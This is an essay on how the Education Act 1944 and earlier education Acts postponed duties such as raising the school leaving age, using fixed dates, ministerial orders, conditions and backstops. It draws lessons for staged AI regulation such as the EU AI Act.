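# Deferred commencement in the 1944 Education Act and its lessons for staged AI regulation

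## How a law can be passed before its duties begin

The Education Act 1944 was the basis of the post-war state school system in England and Wales. It is commonly known as the Butler Act, after R. A. Butler, the minister who took it through Parliament during the Second World War. Derek Gillard, who introduces the text in Education in the UK's *Education Act 1944* (1944), counts it among the United Kingdom's most important education Acts.

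Parts of the Act required teachers and buildings that the country lacked in wartime, so Parliament enacted several duties but delayed their start. The school leaving age rose from fourteen to fifteen in April 1947, the last date the Act allowed. Raising it to sixteen required an Order in Council, which the monarch makes formally on ministers' advice. That Order was made in 1972, and schools first kept pupils until sixteen under it in 1973. The county colleges, which young workers would have had to attend part-time until eighteen, never opened. Money and politics partly explain these different outcomes, but drafting also mattered, because Parliament had used a different legal device to postpone each duty.

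Lawmakers writing rules for artificial intelligence face the same choice. They often want to require something, such as a check against a technical standard, before anyone has written the standard or trained people to do the checking. The European Union set fixed dates in its AI Act. When the standards ran late, the European Commission proposed a conditional start, but the legislators rejected it.

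### Four ways to postpone a duty

A bill becomes an Act of Parliament when the monarch gives royal assent. Its provisions begin to bind at commencement, which may be the same day or later. UK Parliament's *What is an Act of Parliament?* lists the usual possibilities. An Act may start at once, on a set future date, in stages, or at a time the government chooses, in which case a minister signs a commencement order. An Act with no provision about its own start is in force from midnight at the start of the day of assent. UK Parliament's guide to royal assent applies this rule to any Act without a commencement order, which is a little loose, because where Parliament has left the date to a minister, the provisions do not commence until the minister signs an order.

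A deferred duty is one that Parliament enacts now but that binds people later. The simplest way to write one is to set a fixed date. People can plan for that date, and no official has to make a further decision. However, the drafter has to guess years ahead what conditions will be like when the duty begins.

Many Acts leave the date to a minister instead. The Sentencing Act 2026, for example, lets most prisoners in England and Wales out automatically after a third of their sentence rather than half. The prisons minister signed an order on 8 June to start the change on 2 September, but in July a new Prime Minister announced a pause, according to the Hansard Society's *Legislation Watch* (2026). Parliament had debated the releases at length only months before. The Hansard Society, which studies how Parliament works, accepts that ministers need time to set up systems and find money, but calls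 their control over commencement "close to a veto".

A law can also tie the start of a duty to a condition that must be met first. Some conditions require more judgement than others. Under the *House of Commons Commission Act 2015*, which changed the membership of the body that runs the Commons, the main provisions came into force the day after the last of the new parliamentary members was appointed, which nobody could dispute. The 1944 condition for raising the school leaving age to sixteen required much more judgement, because the minister had to be satisfied that the change was "practicable", meaning feasible with the means available.

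Finally, a drafter can join a condition to a backstop date, on which the duty begins even if the condition has not been met. The school leaving age of fifteen had such a date. In a January 1944 speech, recorded in Hansard as *Education Bill*, Butler told the Commons that the age would rise on 1 April 1945, but that if teachers and buildings were lacking he could defer the rise until 1 April 1947 at the latest. New Zealand's official drafting guidance now recommends a backstop whenever an Act leaves commencement to the government. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's *Chapter 15* explains that a government that no longer likes a policy could otherwise thwart Parliament by doing nothing, and that unused law accumulates and makes the statute book harder to read.

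### The start date as a formula

Suppose the residents of a block of flats agree in January that everyone will separate their food waste once the new bins are in the yard. The bins are the condition. The caretaker is the certifier, the person who decides whether the condition holds, and residents get two weeks' notice after the caretaker confirms it. That interval is the lead time. They also agree on a backstop date of 1 June. The arrangement then comes down to one line:

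start = the earlier of (date of certification + lead time) and the backstop date

or, with letters, S = min(C + L, B). If the caretaker confirms the bins on 10 March, the duty starts on 24 March. If the bins come late and the caretaker confirms them on 25 May, two weeks' notice would run to 8 June, so the backstop takes over and residents get one week instead of two. If the bins never come, the duty starts on 1 June anyway, and people have to separate waste that they have nowhere to put. That is the price of a backstop, and it is a real one: a leaving age of fifteen without classrooms would have the same defect.

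Without the backstop, the formula becomes S = C + L, and whether the duty ever starts depends on C. A caretaker who dislikes the smell of food waste can put off ordering the bins, without arguing against the scheme or breaking any promise, and the start can be delayed indefinitely without anyone deciding to cancel it. The default, meaning what happens to the duty if nobody takes any further step, has changed from "it begins on 1 June" to "it never begins".

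The other forms are special cases. A fixed date is B alone. A date of the minister's choosing is C + L with no condition except the minister's willingness to sign. Section 15 of the Care Act 2014 shows how long such a start can be put off. It provided for a lifetime cap on what people pay for social care, but no minister has brought it into force. Successive governments delayed the cap, redesigned it and dropped it, as the Hansard Society notes, yet the section is still on the statute book and ministers could still start it. The Hansard Society also cites a House of Lords Library estimate that 480 Acts from 1960 to 2020 contain at least one provision that has never come fully into force. The estimate shows that dormant provisions are common, but it is a poor measure of how much policy Parliament has lost this way, because an Act counts even if only one minor provision is dormant.

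In practice, people reopen the terms that the formula treats as settled. The Sentencing Act order had a lead time of about twelve weeks, which gave a new government time to change its mind before the order took effect. Parliament can also move a backstop date by passing another Act. MPs in 1944 had seen both kinds of reversal during their careers.

### The Fisher Act of 1918

During the debates of 1944, the Conservative MP Thelma Cazalet Keir asked the Commons to set a date for raising the school leaving age to sixteen. She said that none of them wanted to see "another demi-semi-implemented Fisher Act" (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 March 1944 vol 398 cc710-21*, 1944). H. A. L. Fisher was the minister behind the Education Act 1918, which was meant to keep children in full-time school until at least fourteen and then send those who had gone out to work to part-time "continuation schools".

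The *Education Act 1918* (1918), as published by Education in the UK, required local education authorities to provide enough free continuation schools, and young people to attend them for 320 hours a year, roughly one working day a week. But it did not fix when these duties would begin. Section 52 let the Board of Education, the ministry of the time, decide when the Act came into operation, and the Board could appoint different days for different provisions, areas and classes of person. Parliament set an earliest date for a few provisions, such as the rise in the leaving age, which could not happen before the war ended, but it set no latest date for any provision.

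For young people between sixteen and eighteen, the duty to attend would begin even later, seven years after the appointed day for the younger group. If the Board never appointed that day, the seven years would never begin. Fisher had accepted this delay under pressure, largely from employers, and later wrote that without it "the Bill would not have passed" (quoted in Education in the UK). In a survey by the employers' federation, only 23 of 2,044 firms approved of part-time continuation schools for all children, according to Bamfield's thesis, *The school leaving age* (1967).

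The power to start area by area also caused harm. London opened continuation schools while the districts around it did not. James Chuter Ede, Butler's deputy, and the Liberal MP Sir Percy Harris both described the result in Hansard's *HC Deb 04 April 1944 vol 398 cc1929-31* (1944). Employers asked young applicants whether they lived in London, and turned away those who did in favour of children from Hendon or Willesden, who would not be away at school for part of the week. London parents turned against the schools almost at once. Ede called this one of the contributory causes of the breakdown, so he insisted in 1944 that each new duty should begin on a single day throughout the country.

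The government then began to cut spending. In December 1920 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Austen Chamberlain, told MPs that "schemes involving expenditure not yet in operation" would remain in abeyance. Within weeks the Board issued Circular 1190, which instructed local authorities not to open new continuation schools. The Geddes Committee, a group of businessmen whom the government asked to find savings, recommended further limits on these schools. Education in the UK, following the historian Brian Simon, describes officials as having set aside the requirements of an Act by administrative means. Because the Act gave no date for the duty to begin, they did not need to ask Parliament to repeal it.

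Compulsory attendance at continuation schools survived only in the town of Rugby, where Ede thought large local industries made it unusually easy. In a comment under *The centenary of the Fisher Act, 1918* (Mandler, 2018), a reader recalls continuation schools thriving in Manchester into the 1930s, later than the standard account suggests. This fits the rest of the record if attendance there was voluntary. Fisher also had to postpone raising the school leaving age to fourteen from January 1921, but the Board eventually appointed 1 July 1922 as the start date, and from then on no child could leave before fourteen.

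Section 52 was only partly to blame for the failure of the continuation schools. Oliver Stanley, the education minister in 1936, thought they had failed because they were out of touch with public opinion, and a fixed date would not have made them popular with mill owners or with parents who needed their children's wages. But the open date made the schools easy to abandon. The same device worked well enough for the leaving age of fourteen, which had more support.

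### The Education Act 1936

Parliament tried the opposite method for the school leaving age of fifteen. The *Education Act 1936* (1936), as published by Education in the UK, sets the appointed day as 1 September 1939, a little over three years after royal assent, and gives ministers no power to choose another. Bamfield reports that the government said it needed the time for buildings, teachers and "reorganisation", the splitting of all-age elementary schools into junior and senior ones. Other deadlines depended on the appointed day. Church schools that wanted a building grant, worth between half and three quarters of the cost, normally had to submit their plans at least eighteen months before it.

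Bamfield's figures give little evidence that a date like that sped up the preparations. The share of pupils over eleven in reorganised schools rose from 42.1 per cent in 1932 to 59.0 per cent in 1936, about four points a year. In the first year after the Act it rose by two and a half points, to 61.5 per cent. Bamfield attributes the slow progress to a shortage of money and to the church schools, which reorganised later than the council ones, and the deadline did not quickly fix either problem.

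The duty was also weaker than a leaving age of fifteen suggests. A child of fourteen could still leave for a job if the local authority judged the employment "beneficial" after considering the wages, hours, training and chances of further education. A parent could withdraw a child to help at home in cases of exceptional hardship. Labour MPs claimed that the government expected half of all children to get an exemption, and the correspondent of *The Times* put the figure as high as 85 per cent. These forecasts came from people arguing about the Bill and were never tested.

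In May 1939 an MP asked whether the government might suspend the change. Kenneth Lindsay, the junior education minister, replied that it had no intention of legislating to vary the date (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 May 1939 vol 347 c1599*, 1939). The higher leaving age took effect on the day Germany invaded Poland. Because the Act left out everyone born on or before 1 September 1925, the first children it could have kept at school turned fourteen on 2 September, the day before Britain declared war.

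By then the authorities were evacuating children from the cities. On 9 October, in the debate recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 09 October 1939 vol 352 cc49-77* (1939), Lindsay asked the Commons to suspend a measure that he had spent "countless hours" helping to bring into force. A circular had been enough to stop Fisher's continuation schools, but this duty had a start date in the statute, so suspending it took a second Act, which a minister had to defend in public. Under the circumstances few MPs could have wanted to refuse, and children in England and Wales went on leaving school at fourteen until April 1947.

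## The 1944 Act: three postponed duties and the vote against a date

When Butler took over the education department, he found what he later called a "welter of unfulfilled policy." His 1944 Act revived the two duties left over from earlier, part-time education after school (1918) and a leaving age of fifteen (1936). It added a leaving age of sixteen and delayed the start of all three.

All three belonged to Part II of the Act, which began on 1 April 1945 under section 119, as printed by Education in the UK. But the start of Part II did not settle when each duty would bind anyone. The terms, in outline, were these:

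| Duty | Who decides | Condition | Latest start | Default if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at school until fifteen (sections 35 and 108(3)) | The minister, who can only delay it | Delay allowed only for want of teachers or school accommodation | 1 April 1947 | Begins on 1 April 1945 |
| Stay at school until sixteen (section 35) | The minister, subject to a veto by either House | "Practicable" | None | Never begins |
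| Councils provide county colleges (section 43) | The government, by Order in Council | None | The Order must name a date within three years of the leaving age reaching fifteen | Unclear |
| Young people attend the colleges (section 44) | The minister, by order | "As soon as practicable" after the date for providing them | None | Never begins |

In the Bill that MPs debated, section 35 was clause 33, section 43 was clause 41 and section 108 was clause 99.

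### Fifteen: a date with a limited delay

Section 35 defined the compulsory school age as five to fifteen. The higher leaving age would therefore apply from 1 April 1945 unless the minister intervened, and this time children with "beneficial" jobs would not be exempt.

Under section 108(3), in the text that Education in the UK publishes, the minister could keep the school leaving age at fourteen only if he was satisfied that the country needed more time to provide enough teachers or school accommodation for children between fourteen and fifteen. Saving money was not a ground in itself, and neither was opposition from parents or employers. He did not need Parliament's approval for such an order, and he could revoke it early. The order lapsed two years after Part II began, even if schools still lacked teachers or accommodation.

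Children who turned fourteen and left for work during a delay would not have to return to school when it ended, because under section 114(6) nobody who had passed the leaving age became a school pupil again when the age went up. A delay of the full two years would affect about two year groups in this way.

The Act also allowed for preparation during the eight months between royal assent and April 1945. Section 108(1) let the minister use his Part II powers before Part II began, and require local authorities to use theirs, where he thought this necessary to avoid delay.

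### Sixteen: "as soon as the Minister is satisfied"

The leaving age of sixteen appears in a proviso to section 35, which Education in the UK also publishes. The minister had to lay a draft Order in Council before Parliament as soon as he was "satisfied that it has become practicable" to raise the age. Either House, including the unelected Lords, then had forty days to reject it, not counting any time when Parliament was dissolved or prorogued, or when both Houses had adjourned for more than four days. If neither House objected, the monarch could make the Order. Parliament would not need to pass another Act, which Butler presented as one of the clause's advantages.

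He also relied on the word "shall", telling MPs that the clause laid a definite duty on the minister. It did, but only once the minister was satisfied. Even if the schools had plenty of teachers and classrooms, the minister had no duty to act if he remained unconvinced or had never looked into the matter. The proviso set no number of teachers, class size or share of reorganised schools by which anyone else could tell that the condition had been met. It also did not require the minister to consider the question at any particular interval. Judges later had to decide how far they could question a minister's satisfaction under other Acts with similar wording.

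Section 108(3) also used the word "satisfied", but to the opposite effect. The minister could stop the leaving age from rising to fifteen only if he was satisfied that there was a shortage, whereas the rise to sixteen could not start until he was satisfied that the shortage was over. If he did nothing, the leaving age would rise to fifteen in 1945 and never reach sixteen.

Section 38 applied a leaving age of sixteen at once to pupils registered at special schools, which taught children with disabilities, even while the general leaving age was lower.

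### County colleges: a limit on only one step

The county colleges were to succeed Fisher's continuation schools. Sections 43 to 46, reprinted in *Education Act 1944, Sections 43-46*, covered young people who were over the leaving age, under eighteen and not in full-time education. They would attend for one whole day or two half-days a week, forty-four weeks a year, or for eight weeks a year in one or two blocks. If neither pattern suited a young person's job, the authority could arrange the attendance differently, for 330 hours a year, close to Fisher's 320. A first failure to attend carried a fine of up to one pound. A third could bring a fine of ten pounds, a month in prison or both. An employer who connived at the absence committed the same offence.

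The government had to take several steps before anyone could commit that offence. Under section 43(1), an Order in Council would set the date from which local authorities had to establish and maintain colleges. That date could be no later than three years after Part II began or, if the minister had kept the leaving age at fourteen, three years after that delay ended. The deadline would therefore fall between April 1948 and April 1950.

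An authority still needed an order from the minister listing the colleges it was to run. The minister would first direct the authority to estimate its needs and submit a plan. He would then consider the plan, consult the authority, and make the order. He had to give the direction as soon as he considered it practicable, but the Act set no deadline for the order.

Compulsory attendance came last. Section 44(1) provided that it would start "on such date as soon as practicable after" the date in the Order in Council "as the Minister may by order direct". The three-year limit therefore applied to the councils' duty to provide colleges, but young people's duty to attend them had no deadline. A government could meet the limit without requiring anyone to attend.

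Even the limit on delaying the councils' duty was weaker than the one on delaying the leaving age of fifteen. An order keeping the leaving age at fourteen lapsed automatically after two years. Section 43 restricted the date that an Order in Council could name, but did not provide for the government making no Order. A government that let the three years pass without making one would have ignored what Parliament plainly intended, but the section does not appear to set a day on which the councils' duty would then have begun.

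Other provisions also depended on when section 44 took effect. The old law on continuation schools stayed in force where it was already operating, in practice at Rugby, until compulsory attendance at the new colleges began. Nobody who had turned fifteen before that day would have to attend unless they were already at a continuation school, so the colleges would have added one year group at a time and taken about three years to cover everyone up to eighteen.

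### The amendment of 21 March 1944

Butler had said in January that he did not want a date for raising the leaving age to sixteen because councils needed to finish reorganisation first. Until then, he thought, it would be wrong to keep children at school to that age in all-age schools that could not teach them properly. When the Commons reached the clause on 21 March, Thelma Cazalet Keir moved to replace the proviso with a date. Under her amendment (Hansard, 1944), the leaving age would rise to sixteen a year after Part II came into operation. The rise could be postponed by up to three years in total, but by no more than twelve months at a time, and each postponement needed an Order in Council approved by both Houses.

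Part II was to begin on 1 April 1945, so the amendment put the start at 1 April 1946 and the latest possible start at 1 April 1949. Its supporters nevertheless spoke of 1951. Cazalet Keir expected the leaving age of fifteen to take effect in 1947 at the latest and counted four years from there. But the four years in her amendment ran from the start of Part II, which a delay in raising the age to fifteen would not have moved. If the minister had used his full two years to raise the age to fifteen, he would have had two more years, not four, to raise it to sixteen. The government's drafters met the same problem a few days later with the three-year limit for the colleges, and they amended the Bill so that any delay in raising the age to fifteen would also postpone that limit.

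The amendment would have reversed the default, whatever the date. Butler's clause raised the leaving age to sixteen only if a minister acted and neither House objected. Cazalet Keir's amendment would have raised it unless a minister asked for more time and both Houses agreed, and he would have had to ask again every year. Moelwyn Hughes, the Labour MP who seconded her case, wanted the minister to have to explain each time what he had done since the last postponement and how far he expected to get in the next year, so that the request would not become a formality.

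The Conservative Arthur Colegate also preferred Butler's arrangement, because he thought it odd to ask Parliament for repeated Orders postponing a reform that everyone wanted when a single Order could bring it in. He expected MPs and outside organisations to press for that Order, every week if they liked, which assumed that the interest in education he saw in 1944 would last. Cazalet Keir wanted a date because she expected housing and health to compete with schools after the war, and thought there would "always be good reasons given for postponement".

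### Whether a date would bring the teachers

Almost every speaker claimed to want a leaving age of sixteen. They disagreed about whether a fixed date would help create the conditions for it or would arrive before those conditions existed.

Some local authorities had raised the leaving age on their own initiative between the wars, and W. J. Gruffydd, who sat for the University of Wales, had visited their schools. He found the older pupils rereading tattered class books they had already read many times, because the teachers lacked the time or training to teach them. Councillors had got the credit for being progressive, he said, while "the children themselves were pining away in neglect". He thought that decent jobs would have served those pupils far better. Unlike most opponents of the amendment, he was consistent. When Cazalet Keir asked whether he also objected to a date for raising the age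 to fifteen, he said that he did.

Percy Harris agreed that raising the age was no use without teachers and buildings, but he argued that without a date "we shall not have the buildings or the teachers". Between the wars, many men and women had trained as teachers because they expected education to expand. It did not, and many of them could not find work. The next generation would want some assurance of jobs before they spent years training. Councils also needed to plan their buildings ahead, since they could not "suddenly run up schools" on the day a minister decided to raise the age.

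The formula S = C + L treats C, the date when the condition is certified, as independent of the law. Harris thought that C depended partly on S, the start date that people expected. A student who believes that the leaving age will rise in 1949 can begin a three-year course in 1946 and count on a post at the end. But if students are told only that the age will rise when there are enough teachers, each has to guess how many others will train. If most of them wait, the shortage continues, the minister truthfully reports that sixteen is not yet practicable, and those who waited were right to do so.

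This is a good argument, but a date can draw people into training only if they believe Parliament will keep to it. In Harris's own example, the unemployed teachers of the inter-war years had responded to an expected expansion, and their experience gave later recruits a reason to distrust the next promise. The 1936 Act had also given councils a firm date, but reorganisation did not speed up in the year after it passed.

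The government could also recruit and train teachers itself. In January, Butler had described a scheme of intensive courses for people leaving the forces, paid for entirely by the Exchequer. The more this worked, the less the supply of teachers would depend on what school-leavers and students thought of a clause in an Act. Two days after the main debate, Kenneth Lindsay, who had moved the suspension of the 1936 Act, made a similar point about staff for the colleges. He said it was no good writing in a period of two or three years unless the department began to earmark people now.

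Moelwyn Hughes was more worried about the Cabinet. A future education minister might be satisfied that sixteen was practicable and still fail to persuade his colleagues, who would want the same bricks and workers for other things. The Geddes Committee and the May Committee, which recommended spending cuts in 1931, had shown how easily a government could let others override what Parliament had decided. Hughes wanted a date that ministers could defeat only by asking Parliament to repeal it. Earlier the same day, Butler had agreed to look for better wording in a clause that required councils to set up special schools only as far as was practicable. Hughes said that if "practicable" gave councils a back door, it would give ministers "back gangways".

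Gruffydd said the education minister was as powerless as any backbencher to change the Minister of Labour's policy towards teachers, many of whom were peeling potatoes in the services. Hughes had treated much the same fact as a reason to bind the whole government to a date, but Gruffydd concluded that a date would achieve nothing. Which of them was right depends on whether a statutory date gives a minister any leverage over his colleagues, and neither had much evidence. In 1939 the date had forced ministers to return to Parliament, but the outbreak of war had made their request an easy one.

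Hughes also saw trouble for local planning. The Act required each authority to draw up a development plan for its schools, and Butler wanted the plans to allow for a future leaving age of sixteen. Without a date for that change, Hughes said, an authority could submit a plan that provided only for children up to fifteen and ask how the minister could call it defective. He added that no one could build a school "on the concertina" principle, for one age now and another in a few years' time.

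### Butler's figures

Hansard (1944) records Butler's answer that raising the leaving age to fifteen would take 391,000 extra school places, that raising it to sixteen would take another 406,000, and that the country had lost 150,000 places through the war. The three figures add up to 947,000, at a time when builders had stopped putting up schools except for temporary huts.

He reckoned that the country would need 40,000 to 50,000 more teachers than it had to keep children at school between fifteen and sixteen, in secondary classes of thirty. He attributed at least 14,000 of these to the leaving age of sixteen. That fits his other figure, since 406,000 pupils would fill about 13,500 classes of thirty. The rest were needed mainly to reduce class sizes. He had not allowed for teachers who would retire after the war or for the staff of the new colleges.

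Butler put most weight on reorganisation. It had reached 62 per cent of children in council schools, but only 16 per cent of church and other voluntary schools and 20 per cent of schools in country districts. In the remaining rural schools, two or three teachers might have to cope with every age from five to sixteen. Butler did not think he could oblige parents to leave their children there for two more years, and he could not say when reorganisation would be finished.

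Cazalet Keir had argued that most of the work needed to raise the leaving age to sixteen would already be done. A school built for fifteen-year-olds would have its hall, canteen, gymnasium and playing fields, and would need only "an extra classroom or two and an extra teacher or two". Butler's figure of 406,000 places shows how large those additions were nationally, but she could still have been right about the cost of each, because a place in an extra classroom is cheaper than a place in a new school. Her case was strongest where councils were going to build new schools anyway, and weakest in the villages Butler described.

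Cazalet Keir had a stronger argument when she asked why these objections did not also rule out a date for raising the leaving age to fifteen. The government's White Paper, its published plan for the reform, had warned that if the age rose soon after the war, the arrangements for the older children would be "of an improvised and makeshift character". Butler accepted makeshift arrangements for one more year of school but not for two. He told the Committee that Parliament had been "playing about" with fifteen since 1936 and that it was time to decide. Arthur Greenwood, speaking for Labour, replied that Parliament would now spend many years playing about with sixteen. Cazalet Keir also correctly predicted that Butler would have to delay fifteen, and offered to bet him a new hat on it.

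Some of Butler's critics doubted that the shortages were as fixed as he made out. W. G. Cove, a Labour MP who as a boy had passed an exam that let him leave school for the pit, said that he was on the side of "the improvisers". He pointed out that the country had evacuated its cities without waiting until it was ready. Nancy Astor wanted to ask for volunteers among the people leaving the army. Her Conservative colleague Sir Herbert Williams accused her of planning to fill the schools with untrained staff, and warned that a later Parliament would repeal a date that it could not meet. Lindsay feared that the change would keep younger children in classes of forty or fifty.

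William Astor, Nancy Astor's son, suggested a compromise. Everyone agreed that teachers were the limiting factor, he argued, and the department must know roughly how many its colleges could train. If three years was too short, Butler could work out a realistic limit, perhaps four or five years, and put that in the Bill. This was probably the best chance for agreement in the debate, since it accepted Butler's evidence and still set a date. Butler replied that he could not name a date because recruiting teachers from the forces, training them and dividing them between different parts of the service all overlapped. He also did not want to tie a successor to a promise that might prove impossible to keep. Greenwood replied that Butler was "opening a door of escape for his successor".

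### The vote and the two concessions

Instead of a date for raising the leaving age to sixteen, Butler offered to report to Parliament every year on the progress of reorganisation and the number of teachers available for it. MPs could then judge when the higher age had become practicable and press the minister to act. He also offered to accept a three-year limit for the county colleges, which would look after young people between fifteen and eighteen until the schools were ready.

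Greenwood said the annual report "is giving us nothing", because MPs could already question the minister every year when they debated his budget. He wanted the minister to have to come to the House and ask for each delay. Sir Derrick Gunston, a Conservative, would accept five years instead of three as long as the Bill contained a target. Cazalet Keir said a principle was at stake and took the amendment to a vote.

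The Committee kept Butler's wording by 172 votes to 137. If eighteen MPs had changed sides, the leaving age of sixteen would have had a start date. The division list includes several MPs who, as education ministers, would later have to decide whether sixteen was practicable. Butler's next four successors, Richard Law, Ellen Wilkinson, George Tomlinson and Florence Horsbrugh, all voted to leave the decision to the minister. This reveals little about their own opinions, since all four held posts in the wartime coalition and would have been expected to support it. David Eccles and Quintin Hogg, who held the office after them, voted for a date. *The Spectator* wrote on 24 March that everyone who cared about educational progress, Butler included, sympathised with the MPs who had demanded a date.

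Butler proposed a three-year limit for the colleges on 23 March, in a debate reported by Hansard (1944). Other MPs had tabled limits of one or two years. He said that three would stop a minister from being "dilatory" in telling authorities to establish their colleges. This was accurate, but the aim was modest because the limit did not cover the separate step of making young people attend. William Gallacher, a Communist MP, noticed that a delay in raising the school leaving age to fifteen could push the colleges back to 1950, and asked Butler to fix the date at 1948 regardless. Butler refused because he did not want local authorities to have to carry out every reform in the same year. On 4 April Ede added the words to section 108(3) that tied the two dates together.

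Cove had a different worry, that the people running the colleges would acquire an interest in keeping the leaving age at fifteen, since the colleges would provide part-time education for everyone who left at that age. Butler saw the colleges as a stopgap until the leaving age could practicably be raised to sixteen, but Cove feared they would delay the change. The colleges never opened, so neither view was tested.

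The promised annual report did not reach the statute in the form Butler had described. He had suggested placing it in clause 5, which already required a yearly report to Parliament. As enacted, section 5 required the minister to report on how he had used his powers and carried out his duties under the Act, and on the membership and proceedings of two advisory councils (Education in the UK). It did not mention teachers or reorganisation. The government had offered the part about the councils in a debate on 9 February, to MPs who wanted to know what advice the minister was getting (Hansard, 1944). The section therefore became law as it had stood about six weeks before Butler made his promise.

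Section 5 did not require the minister to count the teachers available for a leaving age of sixteen or to measure how far the schools had got in preparing for it. He could still include these figures in the general account of his duties, and might have argued that they belonged there. But MPs who believed that sixteen had become practicable might have to ask for the evidence from the same minister who was not yet satisfied that it had.

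## 1944 to 1950: the leaving age of fifteen and the county colleges

The Act became law on 3 August 1944. Six days later, Butler moved to postpone raising the leaving age to fifteen. In a secret memorandum to the War Cabinet, *The Postponement of the Raising of the School Leaving Age* (1944), he asked his colleagues for advice. His ministry announced the delay in a circular on 15 August.

On 28 September, Thelma Cazalet Keir asked Butler what new information had reached him in the twelve days between the Act and the circular. He named none, according to Hansard (1944). He replied that he had warned MPs in January that he might need the power to delay, and that the summer's "disturbances" had made an early decision more urgent. These were the flying-bomb attacks, which had set off a new evacuation and burdened local authorities both in the areas people left and in those that received them.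 But the attacks had begun in June, while the Bill was still before Parliament. When Cazalet Keir asked why he had not told the House or amended the Bill, Butler said there was no need, because the Act already gave him the power. He was right about the law, but Emanuel Shinwell, a Labour MP, made the more practical complaint that the government could no longer say when the leaving age would go up.

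Butler read the Act as requiring him to raise the leaving age as soon after April 1945 as teachers and classrooms allowed. Councils therefore knew the latest date for the change, which was more than two and a half years away, but not when it would actually happen.

### From a latest date to a fixed one

Labour won the general election of July 1945, and Ellen Wilkinson took over the ministry. According to Education in the UK, she told the Cabinet in August that the leaving age could not be raised before April 1947 but that it was possible then. Another postponement would need legislation and would embarrass the government. She also argued that councils would not start preparing until ministers showed that they meant to keep to the date. Aneurin Bevan worried about the effect on his housing programme, so the Cabinet handed the question to a committee under Herbert Morrison. In September the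 committee called the change "a test of the government's sincerity" and accepted that many classrooms would be temporary and many classes too large. The ministry announced the date in Circular 64 as 1 April 1947, the last day the Act allowed.

If Wilkinson was right about the councils, the date in the Act had not been enough to get them to start work. They had seen one government abandon continuation schools by circular and another suspend the 1936 Act by statute, so they wanted a government to commit itself. By the time one did, they had eighteen months left to prepare.

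Wilkinson also refused to start sooner in districts that had room. In a written answer in Hansard (1945), she said this would need legislation too, and that young people in adjoining areas would then be free to start work at different ages. London's continuation schools had the same problem after 1918.

### Huts and one-year teachers

The ministry estimated that it needed 200,000 more school places and 13,000 more teachers, on top of normal replacements. About 390,000 children would stay on, so this allowed for one new teacher for every thirty of them but new places for only about half. Butler's figure in 1944 had been 391,000 places. The ministry presumably assumed that existing schools could fit the rest, but by the autumn of 1945 officials knew that 200,000 was much too low.

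Most of the extra rooms were to come from HORSA, the Hutting Operation for the Raising of the School-Leaving Age. Councils listed the classrooms and practical rooms they wanted, and the Ministry of Works put up prefabricated huts. The programme called for a fifth of the huts by 31 August 1946, but Wilkinson admitted that the ministry had completed none by that day (Hansard, 1946). By late October it had placed contracts for 1,528 of the 5,375 rooms on the councils' lists. Butler, now in opposition, asked whether he could look forward to the date for raising the leaving age with equanimity, and Wilkinson replied that he could.

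By December the lists had grown to 5,602 rooms for the period up to September 1948, and the Ministry of Works had instructions to start on 3,786 of them (Hansard, 1946). Seven weeks before the leaving age rose, about sixty rooms were ready, and several hundred huts lacked only components that were in short supply (Hansard, 1947). The minister said that pupils might use the unfinished huts, but "to better advantage" once the parts had come. He was trying to have 3,626 rooms ready by 1 September. In July 1948 the programme was still behind schedule, again because of a lack of equipment, though Hansard (1948) gives no figure for the shortfall.

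This was less alarming than it sounds, because the Act treated a pupil whose birthday fell during a term as the younger age until the term ended. Children who turned fourteen soon after 1 April would therefore have stayed until the summer anyway. The first extra pupils would appear in the autumn of 1947, and their numbers would build up until the autumn of 1948. The schools therefore had five months after the duty began on 1 April before they needed any of the huts.

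Section 109 of the Act also slowed the work. It let councils put temporary classrooms at a church or other voluntary school only if the area's development plan would keep the pupils there permanently. In a paper in the History Commons collection, the minister complained that this limit "seriously hampered" preparations for April 1947 and proposed to remove it.

The teachers were to come from the Emergency Training Scheme, whose intensive courses Butler had described in 1944. The courses lasted one year, and students received allowances for themselves and their dependants, according to the education magazine Tes. The Ministry of Works found premises in camps, hostels and, in Northumberland, Alnwick Castle. In August 1945 the scheme had places for only 546 students, while another 2,108 had passed selection and were waiting (Hansard, 1945). By the end of May 1947 it had 51 colleges with room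 for nearly 12,000, according to the Minister of Works (Hansard, 1947).

Wilkinson aimed to have more than 13,000 trained teachers by the middle of 1948 (Hansard, 1945), more than a year after the leaving age was due to rise. Nearly 12,000 places on one-year courses, added to the earlier output, put that target within reach, but not the larger ambition of 70,000 teachers. Education in the UK reports that 35,000 people attended the courses within six years, whereas Tes reports that nearly 20,000 men and 8,000 women were trained by 1950. The two totals may cover different periods, or one may include students who never qualified. Even the lower total is more than twice the number of teachers needed to raise the leaving age to fifteen.

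### The Cabinet dispute of January 1947

At the beginning of 1947 Britain was short of coal, electricity and workers. On 10 January a committee of ministers under Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor, proposed to put off raising the leaving age to fifteen until 1 September. They calculated that raising it in April would leave the labour force 370,000 people smaller by September 1948. They added that a delay would leave the preparations "much more complete", and more of the huts would certainly have been finished by September.

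The Cabinet discussed the proposal on the evening of 16 January. The Cabinet Secretary's abbreviated notes, in The National Archives' *Cabinet Minutes* (1947), record that Stafford Cripps, President of the Board of Trade, argued for delay. He said that it would need legislation and would add 160,000 to the labour force. That is about five twelfths of a year group, the children who would turn fourteen between April and September. Since the Act did not require children who had passed the leaving age to return to school, a five-month delay would have meant that those children lost a whole year of schooling.

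Wilkinson said that the children a delay would affect had lost more schooling in the war than anyone. They were working-class children, she said, because better-off parents would keep theirs at school regardless. "We are ready now," she told the Cabinet, and credited determination, the help of the Ministry of Works, and the "fact of a date line". Local authorities had been sceptical at first because they remembered the Fisher Act, and she had pledged the honour of the government that this date would stand. If ministers now moved it, she argued, nobody would believe them the next time they set a date.

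Attlee, the Prime Minister, was "horrified" by the proposal. He compared it with the May Committee's cuts and thought it was too late to defer a date in April. Bevan, who had worried about housing in 1945, now took Wilkinson's side. Ede said that taking away a reserve of cheap young labour was a good way to force industry to become efficient. Arthur Greenwood, who had fought for a date for sixteen in 1944, was "shocked". Dalton gave way, saying that his committee had liked this recommendation least and that he hoped the Cabinet would be kinder to the others.

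Wilkinson's account of the date's effect is the best evidence that it changed how councils behaved. She gave it in private to people who could have contradicted her, but she was also fighting for her policy. About sixty rooms had been finished three weeks later, so "ready" can only have meant that the huts were on the way and that the extra pupils would not need them until the autumn.

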